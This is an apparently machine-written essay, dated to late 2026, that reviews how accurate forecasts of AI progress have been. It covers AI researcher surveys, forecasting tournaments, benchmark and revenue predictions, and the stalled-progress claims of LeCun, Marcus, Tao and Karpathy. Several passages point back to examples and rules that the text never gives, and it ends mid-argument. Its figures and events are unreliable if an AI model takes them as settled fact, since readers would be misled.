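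### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began asking people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do various tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. The last two columns give the year by which the combined answers put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do each task.

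| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do the same for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year. In 2023 each respondent answered questions about four of 39 tasks, giving three pairs of years and probabilities for each. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so the published dates depend partly on the analysts' choices.

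### Were the researchers well calibrated?

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they consider 50 percent likely happen about half the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's milestones about seven years later. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside their 90 percent range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

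According to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics advanced more slowly than the 2016 group expected, while language and programming advanced faster. These errors cancelled out, so a different mix of questions would have made the same people look too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The timing of the check also helped the group, because their worst errors were in the predictions that took longest to score. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for students, in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066. In 2023 nobody could mark these forecasts wrong, because AI could do neither and the dates were far off. AI systems now solve research problems much harder than anything in the Putnam, so the 2051 date was about 25 years too late.

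In 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey that had arrived before their median predicted dates and none that had arrived after. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no prediction could yet have proved too optimistic.

The researchers' 10 percent dates are a fairer test. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10 percent chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should arrive that early, however long we wait. But the eight were not independent, because ChatGPT alone reached five milestones. It came out three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

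Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program beat leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 group did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Many respondents evidently did not know what AI could already do outside their own specialities.

Alexander suspects that people asked for a date often pick one that sounds reasonably far off instead of working it out. If so, asking again six years later should give dates six years later. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date across the milestones moved three years later, about half the shift this explanation predicts. On this view, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because it gave the usual answer for a fairly hard problem and that answer happened to be right.

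### How the wording changed the answers

In 2023, the dates in the two right-hand columns of the table of surveys were 69 years apart, though they should be similar. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made far more difference than the arrival of ChatGPT, after which the date for all tasks moved by only 13 years.

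Another difference in wording changed the forecasts, although it should not have. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years and the second after 34.

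Grace and colleagues treat this as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the 2023 team paid respondents, kept the topic vague in the invitation and got a 15 percent response rate, which is normal for a survey of that size. She accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. The answers probably represent what AI researchers say when asked, but the researchers may not firmly believe them.

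Professional forecasters have also given answers about AI that are hard to reconcile. In a survey after a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 26 percent of the superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, thought AI that could fully replace human labour was at least 50 percent likely by 2070. But about 38 percent of the superforecasters agreed that such AI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072.

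### The Riemann hypothesis

In December 2024, Grace's team asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

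AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and found every step valid.

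Read strictly, the Riemann proof does not meet the survey's condition. The 2023 question required AI to solve such a problem "without more input from humans", and Grace's team has kept its questions almost unchanged from year to year. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to a more promising one, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

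Other results probably do. In October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts at least three of these at the level of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which suggests that people did not guide the model much. The median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late on a broad reading, and probably on a narrow one too.

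A median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers had ruled out 2026. Half of their combined probability fell before 2054, and some of it may have fallen in the first two years. Forecasts that give a probability for a fixed date are easier to score. A common method, the Brier score, is

score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

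In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The Riemann proof clearly meets that condition.

| Forecaster | Deadline | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident quarter of LEAP's experts | 2040 | 81 percent | 0.04 |
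| Least confident quarter of LEAP's experts | 2040 | 30 percent | 0.49 |
| Todd | End of 2027 | 7 percent | 0.86 |

One event is too little evidence to rank the forecasters. Events given a 30 percent chance should still happen about three times in ten. Todd also chose a much harder deadline than the panel's, and it was reasonable in 2025 to be pessimistic about meeting it. But experts with the same public evidence disagreed widely, with estimates ranging from 30 to 81 percent.

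### The 2022 tournament

From the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters predicted events related to global catastrophes. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and earned rewards for accuracy and good explanations. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

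Accounts of the tournament differ on how many people took part. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 169 forecasters, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Grace and colleagues give 162, made up of 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Hadshar's figures are better because Hadshar wrote the paper with the institute, which ran the tournament. Most of the experts did not specialise in AI. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered another question about when human-level AI would arrive.

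The tournament's questions about mathematics can now be scored. One was about MATH, a benchmark of problems from contests for strong secondary-school students. In an earlier contest, organised in 2021 by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, superforecasters expected the best model to get about 13 percent right by June 2022 and thought more than 20 percent extremely unlikely. The result was 50 percent. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and thought most of his colleagues were more pessimistic still.

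"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also predicted a limit. The best model scored about 7 percent when MATH was released in January 2021, and the paper argued that if trends continued, larger models alone would not be enough and better algorithms would be needed. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent within 18 months. It was very large, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and took a vote among many attempts. The paper may therefore have been right about size alone, but readers who took it to mean that progress would be slow were wrong.

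In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance to the range where the best MATH score fell, and AI experts had given it 21.4 percent. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent.

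The experts did better on both questions, but they too had thought the actual results unlikely. Across all the questions the institute could score, including many on other subjects, the groups differed only slightly in accuracy. Knowing about AI apparently helped with AI questions, but less than an outsider might expect.

Steinhardt's forecasts improved after he saw his errors. In mid-2022 he forecast a range of possible scores on each benchmark for July 2023. Planned Obsolescence reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at the 66th, both close to the middle. He had the same job and much the same expertise as in 2021, but he now had a year of results to compare with his expectations.

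### Benchmark scores

At the end of 2024, the group AI Digest invited the public to forecast AI's progress during 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI helped analyse the 421 participants' answers. Most participants worked in or studied AI but had five years' experience or less. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score near the start | Median forecast | Result |
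|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |

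The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two of the other three. People who took part because they follow AI closely and expect fast progress are likely to do well in a year of fast progress, so the 2025 results may overstate their skill. Still, participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

In a separate exercise, Nicholas Carlini found that some people forecasting AI were too sure that progress would be fast and others too sure that it would be slow. Errors like these partly cancel in a group's median, so the median can be accurate even when individual forecasts are poor, but anyone relying on a single forecaster is exposed to that person's full error.

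LEAP's members had more experience than the AI Digest's forecasters but did worse on FrontierMath. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32 percent at the end of 2026, which he says was faster progress than most of the panel expected. The best score was already about 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025.

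In October 2026, Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic, and he suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. His ranking is less reliable than the institute's scoring of a fixed list of questions, because he chose which forecasts to compare and has argued since March 2025 that human-level AI might come by 2030.

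The order of the groups also varies with the question. In April 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Todd says a model had reached three hours that same month, so all three groups' medians for eight months later were at most half an hour above what AI could already do.

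### Why one forecaster was too slow

Todd gives unusually specific reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and he thinks he also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up further.

Forecasting a pace between the old trend and the new one was sensible at the time. If the faster pace had been temporary, his forecasts would have been too high instead. Someone with decades of experience would have faced the same choice, because both trends were already visible and no one could tell from them which would continue.

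His other mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise in equal steps. When most problems are unsolved, scores tend to grow exponentially. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 10 percent after another 18 months, but continued doubling would bring it to 32 percent. The doubling has to stop soon after that, but while scores are low, exponential growth is easy to mistake for slow progress.

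He was also wrong about mathematics, for a reason that had little to do with trends. He had thought that solving problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, might be much easier for AI than having new ideas. Many experts agreed, and experience in mathematics should have helped with that kind of judgement.

### Revenue and the economy

Forecasters were bad at predicting revenue, even when they predicted benchmark scores well. The AI Digest's group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Epoch AI looked for explanations other than poor forecasting, such as the questionnaire's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives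 only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters made the same error in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected revenue of only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

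Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and it has had none. This is compatible with the surprising revenue because $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's annual output, so AI companies can grow several times faster than expected without visibly changing the total.

Public opinion moved less than forecasters expected. The AI Digest's group predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. A practitioner who calls AI overhyped could therefore be right about its effect on the economy or public opinion but wrong about what the models can do. The record of forecasts on one of these subjects is poor evidence about the others.

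### Experience in the group data

The researcher surveys contain one direct test of experience. Grace and colleagues divided 208 respondents into four groups by how long they had worked in the field, and found no significant difference between the groups in when they expected machines to do every task better than people. How often other researchers had cited their work made no significant difference either. But respondents with first degrees from Asian universities expected such machines about 11 years sooner than everyone else.

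These comparisons show what people predicted, but nobody yet knows which predictions were accurate. The results suggest that a researcher with 25 years in AI will not give a very different date from one with five. Everyone in the sample had published AI research, so the results don't cover the contrast that matters most to a listener, which is between AI researchers and people in other fields, such as database engineers or translators.

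The sample also includes few people who build leading models. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among those who did not respond. Many of the other respondents study robots, vision or other subjects, so their experience is related to language models but not directly about them. Fewer than 8 percent of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when machines would match people at everything.

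These results don't show which individuals are reliable. Judging a forecaster requires many answers from the same person to questions with known outcomes. Grace's respondents each answered only a handful of questions, and only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016. The tournament and LEAP follow named participants over time, but their AI questions overlap so much that one unexpected model can make the same people right or wrong on most of them.

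The group results can still help in judging an individual researcher's forecast. Since 2021, AI researchers as a group have usually expected slower progress in language and mathematics than actually occurred, so an individual's pessimistic date in those areas is more likely to be too late than too early. The 2016 survey suggests that optimistic dates for robots and video games are more likely to be too early. An individual may have good reasons for disagreeing with the group, though, and the surveys mostly recorded dates and probabilities and seldom the arguments behind them.

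## Language models: named predictions that progress would stall

Surveys record when AI researchers expect a milestone, but rarely why. Several well-known practitioners have publicly explained why they expected language models to fall short, so readers can check their reasons as well as their conclusions.

### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun, whose early neural networks read cheques, was chief AI scientist at Meta when he gave a podcast interview in January 2022. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explained this. Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text, he said, was "never going to learn about this". OpenAI's main language model at the time was GPT-3, so he meant any later model, however powerful. His argument had two premises:

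1. No text explains that objects move with the tables they stand on.
2. A model trained only on text cannot learn what no text explains.

By early 2023, models trained only on text were answering the question correctly. The first premise may be nearly true, but the second is false. A model can learn the fact from sentences that imply it, such as those about waiters carrying trays or coffee spilling when somebody bumps a desk, just as it can learn the sizes of pens and toy boxes in Bar-Hillel's example.

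LeCun defended his view on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman suggested that a model could work out that mugs fall and break from enough jokes about people knocking them over. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world is not present in text.

He supported this with a calculation. A leading model of the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 1,000 trillion bytes, or 50 times the model's training data. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives more than a gigabyte and learns almost nothing. The calculation therefore doesn't show how much data a learner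 needs.

### The argument that errors compound

LeCun also argued that a language model becomes less reliable the longer it writes. It produces one token at a time and adds each one to the text from which it predicts the next. Every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is e at every step, the errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one, then

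chance of n correct steps = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of getting through 100 steps is about 37 percent. The chance of getting through 1,000 is about 0.004 percent. The result depends heavily on e:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37 percent | 0.004 percent | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent |
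| 1 in 10,000 | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption". Errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors in total. If the errors fall at random, about 37 answers will have no errors. If the model misunderstands ten of the questions and makes all its errors there, the other 90 answers will be correct.

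Models can also recover from mistakes. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel describes models that detect a mistake, back up and try something else. A model that writes software can also run it and read the error messages. If a model makes an error in one step out of 100, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37 percent. If it repairs 99 out of 100 errors, only one step in 10,000 contains an error that lasts, and its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error is 99 percent.

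LeCun's argument can be tested against the length of the jobs that models finish, which the research organisation METR measures by the time a skilled person takes to do them. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the length of job that models could complete half the time doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the length grows about 6.5-fold in a year. If the number of steps grows in proportion, then by the formula the rate of unrepaired errors must fall to less than a sixth of its old value over that year. LeCun's argument would predict a ceiling only if that rate stayed the same.

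By April 2026 a model could complete three-hour jobs 80 percent of the time. If we assume, for illustration, that such a job takes 100,000 tokens, the formula implies one fatal error in about 450,000 tokens.

METR's results differ from the formula in another way. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, the jobs a model completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed jobs of a little over two hours half the time. At a constant risk, it should have completed jobs of about 45 minutes 80 percent of the time, but it reached that rate only on jobs of about 25 minutes. Its success rate fell more gradually with length than a constant risk would predict, which makes sense if some short jobs are hard for a model and some long ones are easy.

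As LeCun argued, longer jobs still fail more often, and a small rate of unrepaired errors could ruin a project that takes months. But like Amdahl, he used a correct formula in which an important quantity could change.

### Planning and world models

In the 2024 interview, LeCun argued more broadly that language models could not understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, or could do so only in a very primitive way. As evidence of their weak reasoning, he pointed out that a model uses the same amount of computing on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people spend longer on harder problems.

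He expected that within a few years many systems would plan their answers before giving them, but that their design would be "extremely different" from existing language models. These systems would search among abstract representations of possible answers for the one that scored best, then put it into words.

Half of this forecast came true. In September 2024, six months after the interview, OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. It still produces one token after another, but it produces more of them for harder problems. This is possible because a model's total computing grows with the number of tokens it writes, as LeCun had mentioned. He had also called it "horribly inefficient" to generate many possible answers and pick the best. He may have been right about the inefficiency, but companies built such models anyway.

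His claim about the physical world has held up better. He defines a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts what happens next. A robot with a good world model could simulate sequences of actions before acting, much as engineers have planned the paths of rockets since the 1960s.

LeCun's group at Meta spent about ten years trying to teach networks about the world by having them predict missing parts of pictures and videos. He calls the results a complete failure. When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the exact texture of a carpet not yet in view. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only an abstract summary of what comes next and can leave out such details. His experience building these systems is good evidence about the methods his group tried, but weaker evidence about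 other methods.

He also asked why a system that could pass the bar exam could not learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear a table and fill a dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can after seeing it done once. Robots still can't learn that quickly. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027.

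LeCun's claim that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence therefore remains open. It is becoming harder to test, because the leading models now learn from images as well as text. In 2024 he dismissed adding other kinds of data as "hacks". He has since left Meta to found a company that develops world models, so he has a financial interest in being right. If the company succeeds, its results may support his claim better than his arguments do.

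### Marcus and the wall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. The article is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that diminishing returns were "perhaps" close. His evidence was recent research in which larger models became more fluent but did not improve on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed out that the scaling laws AI companies relied on were observations that might stop holding, not laws of nature.

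His best-known example came from tests he ran with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and asked it to continue. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank the mixture and died.

| Weakness | Evidence in 2022 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning | The cranberry juice story | Mostly gone in text. The best models correctly answer more than 95 percent of a set of questions that people find easy. |
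| Using web searches | GPT-3 could not combine information from basic searches. | Gone. Chatbots do this routinely. |
| Truthfulness | A model cited "some experts" on the benefits of eating a sock after meditation. | Much reduced, but models still state falsehoods with confidence. |
| Unusual situations | A Tesla did not recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road. | Reduced. Driverless taxis handle most streets, but a power failure left many of Waymo's cars blocking junctions. |

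The remaining weaknesses matter most where Marcus said they would, in work where a single error can be serious. He was also right to criticise Geoffrey Hinton for saying in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. But Marcus's title, read literally, implied that deep learning would soon stop improving, and it has improved enormously since.

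People building AI systems disputed the essay at the time. LeCun told VentureBeat in 2022 that there were "no walls being hit" and that progress was, if anything, accelerating. But like Marcus, he doubted that making models bigger would be enough on its own. They differed mainly about what to add, with LeCun wanting better ways for neural networks to learn and Marcus wanting to combine the networks with symbolic AI.

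In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus replied to his critics that progress does not mean progress in all directions, and that he would raise the same concerns again. This is a fair defence of his list of weaknesses, but a weaker defence of the word "wall" in his original title. A wall normally stops all progress, and by 2024 GPT-4 had clearly improved on GPT-3.

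His other reply is that the essay was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He told Communications of the ACM that it explained why scaling "wouldn't get us to AGI". On that reading, nobody has refuted the essay, because AI still can't do everything people can. But it also made claims about what was already happening to AI's reasoning and common sense, which can be checked now.

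Marcus later rejected a prediction that was easier to test. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Marcus's proposed remedy is harder to judge. He wrote that AI would very likely need to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as ordinary software does. He pointed to a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry three to one. Language models now write and run programs and test their mathematics with the proof checker Lean. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus*, he thinks systems that add reasoning steps and tools to neural networks have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", which combines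 neural networks with symbol manipulation.

He has a point about the tools, because a proof checker is symbolic software and checks proofs better than a neural network could. But reasoning steps are mostly text that the network itself writes. The network also learns when to use a tool, and writes the program that the tool runs or the proof that it checks. Symbols therefore have a smaller role than the essay led readers to expect, and researchers did not have to give up on larger neural networks.

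### Tao and the FrontierMath problems

When Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of its problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the problems and expected them to resist AI "for several years at least".

The best score reached 94 percent less than two years after the release, so Tao was wrong even if "several" means only three years. His expectation was a proper limit claim and is easy to judge because he named a test and a rough minimum period.

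In Epoch AI's interviews with mathematicians, Tao also explained why he doubted AI's ability in mathematics. He said it was bad at learning from a failed approach and adjusting its strategy, partly because of its training data. Mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so the papers a model trains on rarely include the failed attempts that came first. Graduate students, by contrast, learn by trying bad ideas and hearing from an expert what went wrong.

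Tao was right about the published record, but models can now also learn mathematics from their own attempts. In the interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explains how they do this through reinforcement learning. The model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts at one problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Karpathy thinks this is a terrible way to learn because it also rewards any wrong turns in a successful attempt. The method still gives models a lot of experience with failure.

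FrontierMath suited this kind of training because its problems have answers that a program can check. Someone who knew mathematics but not the training methods could easily have underestimated how much that would help.

A correct statement about present models can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that on 17 October 2025 the organisation judged less than 70 percent of FrontierMath to be within reach of "today's models". Between them, models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. The estimate was reasonable at the time, but within a year a new model had solved far more than 70 percent.

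### A forecaster's reversal

Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, wrote in 2025 that even the leading models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions. In August 2026, he quoted that sentence in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and wrote that models were now close.

The 2025 sentence described the situation at the time, and he still thinks it was probably true. But he had also suspected language models might be the wrong tool for the job, and he now rejects both of his reasons. He had thought models were poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but then they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He had also thought good forecasting relied heavily on a feel for how things usually turn out, which people get from living.

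He still thinks models have worse judgement than people, but he now believes that human forecasters often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. His experience taught him how people forecast well, but it was a poor guide to what a much faster forecaster would need.

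When de Neufville wrote, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, and they took the top two when it ended in September. He warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. He also discloses that he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he now has a reason to praise them. His reversal is still useful to an outsider because he repeats his old claim exactly and explains which of his beliefs changed.

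### Karpathy on agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by using a computer, instead of only answering a question. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that people who called 2025 the year of agents were overpredicting, and that this would be "the decade of agents". He compared a proper agent to an employee or an intern, and said existing agents could not do that job because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought solving these problems would take about ten years.

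Karpathy had worked in AI for about 15 years and had seen people attempt agents too early. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned by trial and error but succeeded too rarely to learn much, and he later concluded that researchers had needed to build good language models first. When asked why he had chosen ten years rather than one or fifty, he said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

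He also had recent evidence from writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a simple chatbot. He had found agents "not net useful" for it. For example, he had written his own code for coordinating eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with a standard component. They were good at common kinds of code but bad at code unlike anything on the internet. He complained that the industry was pretending agents were amazing when their output was "slop".

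Within three months Karpathy was describing a very different experience. According to The Decoder, he thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese account of how his views changed, reports that by March he had almost stopped writing code by hand. He joined Anthropic in May to work on pretraining.

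Karpathy's October complaint about coding agents described the systems he had used, and his later remarks do not contradict it. But he had not expected the agents to become so useful within two months, and someone who relied on the interview would probably have waited too long to try them again. He has had a financial interest in AI's success since he joined Anthropic, but he changed his mind before that.

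Karpathy's ten-year forecast covers much more than code, and nobody can score it fully until 2035. At least one of the problems he listed remains. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and that it is naive to conclude that GPT-6 can do all office work. Patel nevertheless expects AI far beyond human ability by 2030. Karpathy didn't predict a stall either, and expected agents to keep improving throughout the decade.

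Karpathy has also suggested that people disagree so much about what AI can do because they use different systems. In October 2026 he estimated that one to two billion people occasionally use free chatbots, about 20 million use the leading models for complex projects, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. 凤凰网 notes that these are rough guesses, but they fit his experience that an honest report about agents in October would have misled a listener by January.

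### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey. In the survey's most often quoted result, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

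Whether the respondents were right depends partly on what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released o1 six months before the report appeared, and chatbots could already search the web and run programs, so reasoning training and tools were both current by date. But many researchers in early 2025 still used "scaling" to mean pretraining larger models on more text. A respondent who meant that could accept everything reasoning models have done since and still claim to have been right.

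Under the rule for narrow and broad verdicts, progress from more reasoning training counts against the broad claim, because the resulting systems are still called language models and still work by predicting tokens. Tool use is harder to judge. Searching the web or running a program leaves the model unchanged, so a system that reached AGI mainly by learning to use ordinary software would count against the sceptics. If the system instead depended on a large new symbolic component designed by hand, Marcus and others who wanted such components could reasonably claim to have been right.

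The prediction cannot be judged yet, because the survey set no deadline and AI has not reached AGI in the sense of doing any intellectual work that people can do. Success would not by itself show that the 76 percent had judged badly, since they called it unlikely rather than impossible.

The survey is often cited as evidence that AI progress is about to stop, but the respondents were not asked about that.

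## When experience makes a forecaster reliable

In October 2025 Karpathy accurately described what coding agents could not do, but his description was out of date within three months. Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a closely related one, and they have a fairly good explanation for this.

### Regularity and feedback

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman was better known for studying intuition that fails, including his own. As a young officer in the Israeli army he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The two men expected to disagree when they compared their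 views. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment is regular, so that signs an expert could notice are reliably connected with what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock pickers fail the first, because if a public sign reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

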